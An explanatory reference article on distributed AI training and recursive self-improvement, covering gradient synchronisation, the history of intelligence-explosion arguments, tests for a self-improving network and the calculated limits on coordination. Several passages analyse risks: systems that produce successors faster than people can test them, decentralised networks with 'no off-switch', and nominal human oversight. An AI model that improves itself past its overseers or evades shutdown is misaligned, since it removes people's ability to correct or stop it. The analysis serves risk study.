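# Could a Network of Machines Learn and Improve Itself as One System?

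## How many machines train one model, and where the idea of self-improvement comes from

Distributed training means training a single AI model on many machines at once. Developers train every leading language model this way because one chip would take too long. Recursive self-improvement is an older and more speculative idea, in which an AI system improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. Machines that train together already end up with the same knowledge, but people write the training procedure, choose the data and decide what to change next. If a network took over those jobs, it might improve itself as one system.

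### One training step on four machines

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that hold what it has learned. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them in small steps. In each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, and calculates how quickly that error would rise or fall as each weight increases. These rates form the gradient. The computer subtracts a fraction of the gradient from the weights to reduce the error, then moves on to the next batch.

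A made-up model with one weight shows how four machines share a training step. The model predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by the weight, and all four machines start with a weight of 2.0. Each machine learns from one trip. It calculates its gradient by multiplying the amount the prediction falls short of the true fare by the distance, because changing the weight affects the prediction more on a longer trip.

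| Machine | Distance | True fare | Prediction | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 km | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| B | 2 km | 5 | 4 | +2 |
| C | 1 km | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 km | 3 | 4 | −2 |

The machines exchange these four numbers and average them to get (1 + 2 + 0 − 2) / 4 = 0.25. Each machine then changes its weight by the same fraction of the average, say 0.4, so all four now have a weight of 2.1. The sum of the squared errors over the four trips falls from 3.00 to 2.90, although the error on machine D's trip grows. One machine with all four trips would have reached the same weight, but more slowly.

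Engineers call this exchange synchronisation. If the machines had skipped it and each applied its own gradient, they would be four different models, with weights of 2.4, 2.8, 2.0 and 1.2. Those weights still average 2.1, so one step without synchronising does no harm. After a second such step the average is 2.16, whereas synchronised machines would have stayed at 2.1, the best value for these trips. Low-communication training, in which machines take many steps before synchronising, has to keep this drift small. Transformer, a news site on AI policy, reports in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the chips in a conventional run update each other several times a second. That much traffic limits how far apart the machines can be.

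### Three ways to divide the work

The taxi example uses data parallelism. Every machine holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the examples, and synchronisation keeps the copies identical. This arrangement is the easiest to spread over long distances because the machines exchange nothing until they finish a step. The drawback is that a large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so in practice each copy occupies a group of chips, and another method has to divide the model among them.

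Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. A layer is one stage of the model's calculation, and most of its work is multiplying the incoming numbers by a large table of weights. If the table has 8,000 columns, four chips can hold 2,000 columns each and compute a quarter of the results each. They must then combine the quarters before the calculation can go much further. This happens many times in a single training step, so engineers normally confine tensor parallelism to chips with the fastest links between them.

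Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a block of consecutive layers. In a model of 80 layers, the first machine might hold layers 1 to 20 and the second 21 to 40. Each machine passes its intermediate results to the next, and once the last one has computed the error, the information needed for the gradient travels back along the chain. Only neighbours communicate, which keeps traffic down, but the fourth machine sits idle until the first three have finished. Engineers reduce the waiting by splitting each batch into smaller portions that follow one another down the chain, though some idle time remains.

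Large runs combine all three. Researchers have reduced the need for constant contact most in data parallelism. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that often cut synchronisation between copies by a factor of up to 500, and leaves open whether tensor or pipeline parallelism allows anything similar. Electricity is a large part of the motive. The paper puts the largest training runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts, with projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, and that much power is hard to find in one place. Google had already trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4.5.

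### Training a model and running one

Developers train a language model in phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict vast amounts of text, mostly from the internet, in steps like the one above. Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model on its own attempts. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a version in which the model writes answers to problems that a program can check, and training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Both phases change the weights, but reinforcement learning needs fewer updates between chips because much of the effort goes into generating attempts, which machines can do separately. Transformer suggests that this could push companies towards spreading their training out, although Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI cautioned there that researchers understand the newer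 method less well.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, differs from training because the machine reads the weights to produce an answer but doesn't change them. A company may run a hundred thousand copies all day without changing the weights of any of them. If one copy finds a clever method, the method doesn't reach the others until someone trains the model on a record of that success or puts it somewhere the other copies can read. Test-time training is one exception because it changes the weights while a model is in use, but Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that such updates last only for a session.

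The second route, putting the method somewhere other copies can read it, depends on the software around the model. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It looks at the state of a task, takes an action such as executing some code, looks at the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The scaffold (Chen and colleagues say "harness") is everything that turns a model into an agent, including the instructions, the tool definitions, the stored memories, any library of saved skills and the code that passes work from one agent to another. A scaffold consists of ordinary files, so both people and the agent can inspect and edit it, and these edits can accumulate indefinitely while the weights stay frozen. A network can therefore keep what it learns in the weights or in the scaffold, and a group of agents may get better at its work without any training in the sense of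 the taxi example.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The second idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needs only a few lines for the argument:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
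3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first three steps are hard to fault, since the third more or less follows from the definition. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, which assumes that each generation of machines can design the next. Good does not discuss whether the design problem might get harder faster than the designers get better. He also starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, so his argument does not cover a machine that is good at some parts of research and poor at others.

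Good did try to show that the starting point was attainable. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, because there was an easier and more usual way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would produce ultraintelligence. He expected it within the twentieth century, and had guessed 1978 in an earlier essay. Both dates were wrong, but this counts against his estimate of the difficulty more than against his argument, since none of its four steps depends on a date.

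Good discusses self-improvement in the literal sense only to answer an objection. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Good also wrote about networks. In the earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that machines would do well to communicate so that they could act as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over human committees, limited to slow speech. He thought that once the links between machines were close enough, whether they were one machine or many would be only "a matter of definition". He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting by satellite and deciding to join together. By 1965 he was assuming that the first ultraintelligent machine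 would be "ultraparallel", with a great many parts working at once, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters. He assumed this because the brain is far more parallel than any computer of the time, though he allowed that a machine built from reliable components might not need to be.

In a footnote to the 1962 essay, however, Good suggested that past a certain number of neurons, a real or artificial brain might face "insuperable problems of organisation", just as businesses and countries can be too large. He offered this as a possible explanation of why people are not much more intelligent than they are, but said he found other explanations more acceptable. The footnote is the earliest statement here of a serious difficulty for a self-improving network, which is that the problems created by adding machines may outweigh the added ability.

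### From seed AI to recursive self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, turned Good's outline into something closer to a design goal. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defines a "seed AI" as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky distinguishes the improver from the material it improves. Human culture has grown at an accelerating rate because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains that acquire it have stayed much the same. He calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, gains in the material also make the improver more intelligent.

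By that standard, ordinary distributed training is weak self-improvement at most. Each step improves the weights, but the procedure that changes them stays as the engineers wrote it. Yudkowsky was cautious about how soon strong self-improvement would matter. He expected human programmers to dominate the early stages and warned against relying on "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core".

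Like Good, he suspected that counting minds is a human habit. If AIs could exchange memories and skills in the form in which they store them, the firm line between a group and an individual might turn out to be peculiar to people. He thought it possible that no project would ever choose to divide its hardware among several AIs, since one human's advantage over six chimpanzees is far greater than six humans' advantage over one human.

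Early writers tended to imagine self-improvement as a program rewriting its own source code. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the strictest version. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Neural networks looked unpromising because nobody can read their weights and edit them the way a programmer edits code. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Recursive self-improvement* still lists them among designs that would have a harder time improving themselves. But researchers regularly improve neural networks in other ways, such as through better data, better training code and more experiments, and AI systems can contribute to each of these.

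*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, without any single AI rewriting itself. Improvement is recursive only if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A laboratory doesn't meet this condition just because AI writes more and more of its code. The paper reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for the stronger case in which AI systems do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing the improvements, with limited human direction.

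Chen and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of self-improvement by their standard of success. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external measure, such as a set of tests. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the measure or the improvement process itself. Nearly all the papers in their survey concern the bounded kind, usually with people auditing the results.

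But a network could become far more capable without any of this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, treats large collectives of agents and recursive improvement as separate pathways that may run in parallel. A self-improving network would follow both at once.

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. People disagree about how rapid this would be. A slow, or soft, take-off might last years or decades, while a fast, or hard, one might last months or less. LessWrong's entry *Intelligence explosion* distinguishes hard from soft take-off only by the speed with which AI reaches its physical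 limits. A take-off is discontinuous if ability jumps from one system to the next with nothing in between. A fast take-off need not be discontinuous, because it can still pass through every intermediate level.

### Why the question belongs among catastrophic risks

Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins. People inside AI companies have since voiced similar worries. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) cites Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic, he publicly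 charged that the two "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Part of the danger is timing. It takes weeks or months of testing for people to find out what a new model can do and whether it behaves as they intended. If a system produces its successor faster than that, the test results describe a model that is no longer in use. By then, a fault that the tests would have caught may have passed into the successor, which has already begun work on the next model.

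Spreading the system over many machines makes it harder to stop. Kryś and colleagues distinguish training across distant sites under one coordinator from decentralised training, in which volunteers supply the machines and nobody is in charge. A government can order a coordinator to shut the run down. In a fully decentralised network, there would be no obvious person to order, and the network would handle the loss of a machine as a routine fault, reorganising itself and continuing to run. People who work on decentralised AI call this the "no off-switch" problem and have no clear solution.

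These dangers can occur separately. A system inside one company's data centres has an operator but might still improve faster than the company can test it, while a leaderless network might learn too slowly to be dangerous. The worst case combines both dangers, and it was still hypothetical when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, also told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing power to train the most advanced models, even if the training is spread across several sites.

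## What would make a network one self-improving system

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a self-improving system, and many of their definitions describe a single agent. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), for instance, counts an agent as recursively self-improving when it changes itself, keeps the changes, and uses the changed version both for its ordinary tasks and for making further changes. For a thousand machines, this definition does not address whether they all change together or who supplied the examples they learned from. The four tests below address both points, but they are this reference's own way of sorting cases, not a standard of the field.

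1. Shared learning: does what one machine learns change all the others, and how soon?
2. Own signal: does the network learn from its own work, or from data and goals that people supply?
3. Reflection: can the network change its learning procedure?
4. Compounding: does each improvement make later ones easier or faster?

### Applying the tests

Computers have an advantage over people in shared learning. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical AI instances can pool the raw learning signal by averaging their gradients, as the machines in the taxi example did. Models of different designs cannot, because a gradient lists changes to one model's particular weights. They have to exchange records, code or advice, and a record of another machine's decisions may not be enough to learn from. Suppose a machine restarts a server in response to an alarm, but the log records only the restart. A model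 that trains on the log learns that restarts happen, but not when to restart a server. The speed of sharing also varies, from a fraction of a second in synchronised training to months if copies have to wait for the next release.

A network can partly pass the own-signal test. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, but people gave it the rules and the definition of a win. A network would pass fully only if it also chose its tasks and decided what counted as success. It would still need a standard, because Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as getting better according to an evaluator, which may be a set of tests, a proof checker, another model or a person. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed check their results against a target that a machine can verify.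 It argues that a field gets a self-improvement loop if its results can be checked, whether or not models are already good at the work. Networks should therefore come closest to passing in programming and mathematics.

Compounding is easy to misjudge because research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose a network runs 1,000 experiments to find a change that cuts the compute needed for all its training, including its experiments, by 10%. Finding the next 10% saving takes 1,200 experiments, which now use as much compute as 1,080 did before. That is more than the first round used, so progress has slowed, but it is less than the 1,200 experiments would have used without the first change. The first improvement made the second easier, so the network's improvements compound even though it isn't speeding up. An intelligence explosion needs compounding strong enough to outweigh the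 growing difficulty.

Federated learning, a middle case, trains a shared model on data that stays on people's phones. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016, and Google has used it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. A server sends the current model to a sample of phones that are idle and charging. Each phone takes several training steps on what its owner has typed, then returns only the change in its weights. The server averages these changes, applies the result to the shared model and starts another round with other phones. Because each phone takes several steps alone, this is a form of low-communication training.

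| Test | Ordinary distributed training | Federated learning on phones | Hypothetical network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared learning | Yes, at every synchronisation | Yes, but a phone benefits only when it receives a new version | Yes, every night |
| Own signal | No, people choose the data and the objective | No, the model learns from what people type | Yes, from tasks it sets and checks itself |
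| Reflection | No | No, engineers set the procedure | Yes, it tests and adopts new training methods |
| Compounding | No | No, better word prediction does not help to train the next model | Yes, savings pay for more trials |

Federated learning comes closest to a network training on its own output. When a phone keyboard suggests a word and the user accepts it, the model's output becomes part of its later training data. But the user still decides whether the word was right, and the phone would have nothing to learn from if nobody typed.

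The hypothetical network might consist of 10,000 machines that run copies of one model and write software, including the software that trains them. Every night they train on the day's successes and synchronise. Some machines test changes to the training procedure on small models. The network adopts the changes that let it learn more from the same amount of computing, then uses the computing this saves to run more trials.

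### What counts as reflection

"Reflection" here means that the system inspects its own results and changes how it learns because of them. An engineer could check this from records by comparing the learning procedure before and after the change and finding out what prompted it. Reflection in this sense doesn't require self-awareness, which the word suggests in everyday use but which nobody knows how to test for in a machine. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues say that "self" in "recursive self-improvement" only means that the process acts on itself.

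Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, similarly define self-improvement as a system's capacity to inspect, evaluate and deliberately modify its own learning mechanisms and operating logic. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, got better with experience, but they classify it as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one because its learning algorithm stayed fixed.

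Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, came much closer. It stored its problem-solving rules of thumb as data that it could modify and test. However, Ren and colleagues note that it depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. EURISKO could generate changes to its methods but could not reliably identify which ones were worth keeping. In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues automated that selection with their success-story algorithm, which undoes a system's changes to itself unless they have increased its rate of reward over the long run.

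A language model that criticises and rewrites its own answer may look reflective without passing the test. Any improvement is lost when the task ends unless something stores it, and there may be no improvement at all. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that, without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse. They also describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which self-revision mostly improved style and fluency. Faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently.

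A network could also do AI research without reflecting. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) observes that agents now carry out whole research projects and make other models cheaper to train, but the research process becomes no more efficient. The agents would pass the reflection test only if they applied such results to their own learning.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on one project or many

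One program could pass all four tests, but so could a large collection of programs, companies and people. In a series of blog posts in late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about which to expect. Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

"Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local rise in one AI's ability. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes him describing a rise over weeks or hours to a level far above anything else in existence. Reuben Adams quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky called an AI that rewrites its own source code the "purest case" of an intelligence explosion. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a process that can improve other processes should either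 stall or improve very rapidly when applied to itself. In his view, progress at anything like a human pace would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate.

That argument is weaker if part of the loop stays fixed. A program that rewrites itself still has to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips, a point Genewein and colleagues make about AI researchers in general. These delays could limit a self-improving system to a moderate pace for a long time.

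Hanson doubted that one project could pull so far ahead of everyone else. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky exchange, he imagined UberTool, a firm that assembles a set of tools that improve one another and keeps them to itself until it outgrows the rest of the economy. He objected that tools already help improve other tools throughout the economy, so UberTool would have to do this better than all other firms combined, while giving up the revenue from selling its tools. Hanson also saw intelligence as a great many separate abilities, with no single place to improve them all. In a passage of *The Age of Em* reproduced by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he wrote that a local explosion seemed to him to require a small team to find one big innovation in AI architecture.

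The record so far supports Hanson on the size of improvements. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, largely through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. It is less clear that improvements spread. The evaluator METR recently assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help other companies develop similar techniques. A company that found hundreds of small improvements and kept them to itself would fit Hanson's account of where progress comes from, but could still pull ahead as Yudkowsky expected.

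Yudkowsky also argued that AIs of different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. This is still true of weights, since two companies' models cannot average their gradients. Papers, code and tools pass between companies much more easily, and one company's model can learn from another's answers. How far an improvement spreads therefore depends on its form as well as on secrecy. Yudkowsky did not treat it as settled either whether take-off would happen in one project or across the whole economy. *New report*, which introduced his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013, includes this question in its list of problems.

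Ten thousand machines that train one company's model are local in Yudkowsky's sense, even if they are in data centres on several continents. They are local because the gains stay inside one project, so this dispute is not about the number of machines.

### Collective superintelligence and AI services

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. He expected it to do best on problems that its members could divide up and work on separately. He also thought that with enough integration the members might become a single mind, so a network could be more or less unitary. However, his definition covers only ability, so a billion frozen copies of a capable model might meet it without passing any of the four tests.

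Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by performance, so they don't have to separate individuals from collectives. A superintelligence in their sense reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a problem, and it might consist of millions of instances. A collective could matter most if single models stopped improving at about human level while computing power kept growing. Developers could then run millions of copies, and the organisation might be cleverer even though no single copy was. Good noted that slow speech limits human committees. Machines don't have this limit, so an AI manager could talk to every worker without the layers of management that large human organisations need.

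Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. Copies of one model can also work in parallel, but researchers do not yet know how much of the second benefit they can get from being given different instructions. Genewein and colleagues think the gains in current AI collectives often come from parallel work, because specialisation among the agents tends to be superficial.

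Adding members does not alone make a collective self-improving. Genewein and colleagues describe a cycle they call cooperative recursive self-improvement. Specialisation saves resources, and the collective uses the saved resources to add members and new specialities, which save more. They compare this with human history, in which Einstein could work on relativity only because other people grew his food. A collective might also compound its gains by writing better code and designs for its successors, or by building up proofs, tools and data that later systems can use. But if it only accumulates useful material, it can pass the compounding test without changing how it learns.

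K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed comprehensive AI services as an alternative to a single self-improving agent. In this model, many systems each perform a bounded task, and some of them develop new services. The whole collection has general ability, and AI research can speed up without any one system rewriting itself.

In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argued that this had already begun. Researchers once had to derive the gradient by hand for each family of models, until Theano and similar software automated the work and opened the field to many more people. Better methods of choosing training settings often made the search at least ten times more efficient than trying every combination on a grid. Many research tools are now AI systems, and the research they assist improves them in turn. Drexler expected a revolution if all the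 bottlenecks were removed, though removing any one of them would bring only incremental change.

Drexler describes a real mechanism, but it sets a low bar, since engineers have used machine tools to make better ones for two centuries. AI services pass the compounding test in the same way, and they share learning only when somebody adopts a new tool. As long as people pick the problems and assemble the tools, the services fail the tests of own signal and reflection. Drexler calls the present feedback "human-mediated", and he prefers an open arrangement of tools because he thinks it offers the same practical value as a single powerful agent at lower risk. But he says that coordinating the tools is a task like any other. If an AI system took over that task, the services could behave much more like one system, even if each part remained narrow.

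### Where the system ends

Other papers from 2026 agree with *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a whole research arrangement, including its people, can be self-improving. *MetaRSI / RSI2* argues that the unit of progress is the loop rather than the model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the idea mathematically. The system it describes includes the AI models that assist research and everything needed to generate, evaluate, train and deploy their successors, and human researchers may remain part of it.

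Burtsev also distinguishes the closure of the loop from the autonomy of the machines. He defines closure as the fraction of the potential gain from better AI that survives the research process and makes later research more productive. A laboratory has high closure if its staff quickly check and adopt good ideas from AI, even with people involved throughout. A highly autonomous workflow has low closure if its results fail evaluation or are never used in the next model.

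This would not satisfy Salvaggio, who asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He argues that something has to generate the signal a system learns from, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. A closed system that cannot redirect itself, he says, is like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Agents in a swarm are usually copies with the same training, so they may not supply the variety the learning loop needs. In current laboratories, people supply much of that variety, and counting them as part of the system can hide how much the machines depend on them.

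A laboratory together with its staff is therefore hard to classify. It passes all four tests to some degree, since colleagues share what they learn, the laboratory learns from its own experiments and revises its methods, and better tools speed up the next project. But a good laboratory could have passed in 1990, when AI did none of the work. If only the machines count as the system, the same laboratory may fail, because every staff decision is then outside input.

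The presence of people is a poor guide to whether a network improves itself. Suppose agents at a laboratory propose 20 changes to the training procedure each week, and a committee adopts two of them. The machines fail the reflection criterion because people choose how the models learn. If the laboratory replaces the committee with a program that the agents wrote, and the program happens to pick the same two changes, the machines pass, even though the models improve exactly as before. If the committee stays but approves the agents' top two proposals without reading them, people are formally in charge but have no effect on the outcome. Chen and colleagues classify systems by whether a person reviews each change, audits the outcomes or is absent. Their classification would formally place the inattentive committee with the most closely supervised systems. Measuring how often people's decisions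 change what the network does would be more informative.

The right boundary for the system depends on the purpose. It makes sense to include the staff when forecasting the speed of AI progress, because a laboratory can accelerate while people still make the important decisions. Burtsev extends the boundary to groups of laboratories, which in his model can amplify one another's progress when none could do so alone. But people have to be outside the boundary if the purpose is to judge whether they can still stop or redirect the process. Otherwise, their contribution would be counted as the system's own. The four tests concern control as well as speed, so here they apply only to the machines and their software, and a network that passed all four could keep improving without its staff.

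## Calculated limits on coordinating thousands of machines

The hypothetical network in the previous section has 10,000 machines that train on each day's successes and synchronise every night. We can estimate whether real machines could share what they learn that quickly without building the network, because the main obstacles can be calculated. These calculations apply only to the first test, shared learning.

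### Bandwidth

To synchronise, each machine has to pass on a number for every weight twice, once to add its own gradient to the total and once to hand round the finished average. The time this takes is:

time per update = 2 × number of weights × bits per weight / link speed

The number of machines does not appear in the formula, so adding machines does not shorten an update. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies the formula to training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion weights, on home computers with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

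1. Each update moves 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, or about 43 trillion bits.
2. At 60 million bits a second, that takes about 716,000 seconds, or just over 8 days.
3. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. With 63 million tokens in a batch, that makes about 235,000 updates.
4. At 8 days each, 235,000 updates take about 1.9 million days, or roughly 5,000 years.

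The result optimistically assumes that each home computer can hold the whole model, which would need 2.7 terabytes of memory at 32 bits per weight. But it also makes the pessimistic assumption that the machines synchronise after every step and send every number in full. Epoch AI expects methods that relax these requirements to keep bandwidth from being the main constraint. The hypothetical network synchronises only once a night. In eight hours, a 60-megabit link could synchronise a model of 27 billion weights, while DeepSeek-V3 would need 25 such nights.

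Companies can also lay their own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a ring of 23 data centres in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre, that would train a model of 72 trillion weights. Sending data both ways round the ring removes the factor of two, so at 16 bits per weight each link would carry about 1.15 petabits per update. A 6-petabit-per-second link would take about 190 milliseconds to send this, plus 24 milliseconds for the signal to travel. Each step takes nearly 5 seconds of computing, so synchronisation would add less than 5% to the training time.

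Such a link is 100 million times faster than the home connection and has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates the whole network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the computing equipment inside them. Bandwidth therefore severely limits volunteers, but it would be a small part of the budget for a company that can afford the rest of the project.

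### Data movement and latency

Fast cables between sites do not help if the chips inside each site spend their time waiting for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a training run can get before this happens. Their best guess was that a three-month run becomes inefficient past about 2e28 FLOP (a 2 followed by 28 zeros), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

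The loss of efficiency starts inside the chip. Nvidia's H100, a GPU (the type of chip used for most AI training), can perform about 299 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. Multiplying two square tables with sides of length *d* takes *d*³ of these operations and moves 3*d*² numbers. At one byte per number, the chip performs *d*/3 operations per byte, so sides of about 896 keep its memory and arithmetic units fully used. If engineers spread the work over more chips, so that each handles tables with sides of 448, each chip performs only 149 operations per byte and its arithmetic units sit idle about half the time. Traffic between chips causes a similar problem, because smaller pieces of work need more communication per calculation.

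The figure of 2e28 depends on several assumptions:

- The run lasts three months and uses H100s, which never fail.
- The model is dense, meaning that all its weights take part in processing every token. Sparse models, which use only some of their weights at a time, could reach about 7e28.
- The model trains on 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that DeepMind researchers found in 2022 to make the best use of computing power.
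- "Inefficient" means that the chips run at less than 80% of the speed that one chip can sustain alone.
- Batches grow only slowly as models get larger.

A company could go past this limit by buying more chips and accepting the waste. But at about 2e31 FLOP, it would reach a limit that it could not overcome by spending more, which the researchers call the latency wall. Latency is the delay before a message arrives or a calculation starts, however fast the hardware is after that.

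Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works through an example. A model with 120 layers needs two multiplications of large tables per layer on the way forward and two on the way back, which makes 480 in sequence. If each takes at least 9 microseconds, a training step cannot take less than 4.3 milliseconds. Three months have room for about 1.8 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens in a batch, the run can cover 7.3 quadrillion tokens, enough for a model of about 370 trillion weights, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. In general:

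largest model = training time × batch size / (80 × number of layers × latency)

The 80 is the product of the four multiplications per layer and the 20 tokens per weight. The number of chips does not appear in this formula either, because the delays come one after another and extra chips cannot shorten them.

These calculations date from 2024, when the largest known run had used about 5e25 FLOP. Training runs were then growing four to five times a year, a rate that would have taken developers to 2e28 FLOP in around three years. Epoch AI later estimated that its plan for a 23-site run would need 100 times as much computing as Grok 4, then the largest run to date. That puts Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP, one-fortieth of the 2e28 limit. Cost may also limit training runs before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September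 2024 rental prices.

The weakest assumption is the one about batch size. The limit on computing rises with the square of the batch size, and a few days before the paper came out, Zhang and colleagues published measurements that allowed batches to grow faster than the paper assumed. When Epoch AI reran the model with their figures, efficiency began to fall at about 3e30 FLOP instead of 2e28. An even faster growth rate, from DeepSeek's experiments, moved the limit to 3e33, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought this rather optimistic. By comparison, they expected better links between chips to raise the limit by a factor of 100 at most.

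The 23-site plan comes to 5e28 FLOP, which exceeds the original limit but does not refute it, because Epoch AI treats coordination inside each site as already solved. The plan also depends on batches of 1.1 billion tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens, the same run would need 500 million steps in 100 days. Each step would have to finish in 17 milliseconds, but a signal takes 24 milliseconds just to get round the ring.

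### Batch size

In data parallelism, each machine works on a share of the batch, so a larger network needs a larger batch to keep every machine busy. A larger batch gives a better estimate of the gradient, but beyond some point a better estimate is of little use. In the taxi example, four trips gave an average gradient of 0.25, but four other trips might have given 0.6 or −0.1. An average over 4,000 trips would be close to the true figure for all trips, and an average over 4 million would hardly differ from it. The extra machines would only refine an estimate that was already good enough, and the model would still take just one step per batch.

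Sam McCandlish and colleagues described the trade-off in 2018 with a formula that researchers still use:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of training steps and E the number of examples that the model needs to reach a given level of error. Smin is the smallest possible number of steps, which would require infinitely large batches. Emin is the smallest possible number of examples, which would require very small batches. If a run takes twice the minimum of both, each bracket equals 1 and the equation holds. The batch size is then 2Emin divided by 2Smin, or Emin/Smin, which researchers call the critical batch size.

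The table applies the formula to a made-up model that needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens. Its critical batch size is therefore 1 million tokens. Each machine handles 1,000 tokens per step.

| Machines | Tokens per batch | Steps | Total tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 250,000 | 50,000 | 12.5 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 4,000 | 4 million | 12,500 | 50 billion |
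| 16,000 | 16 million | 10,625 | 170 billion |

Going from 250 machines to 1,000 cuts the number of steps by 60%, but going from 4,000 to 16,000 cuts it by only 15%, and the run has to process more than three times as many tokens. The run would need at least 10,000 steps no matter how many machines were used.

The critical batch size for a real language model has to be measured by experiment. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models at the chip company Cerebras and worked out how many tokens each batch size needed to reach the same error. The formula fitted their results well, except at very small batch sizes. When trained on the same amount of text, a model with 610 million weights reached an error of 2.56 with batches of 252 text sequences, but only 2.89 with oversized batches of 8,064.

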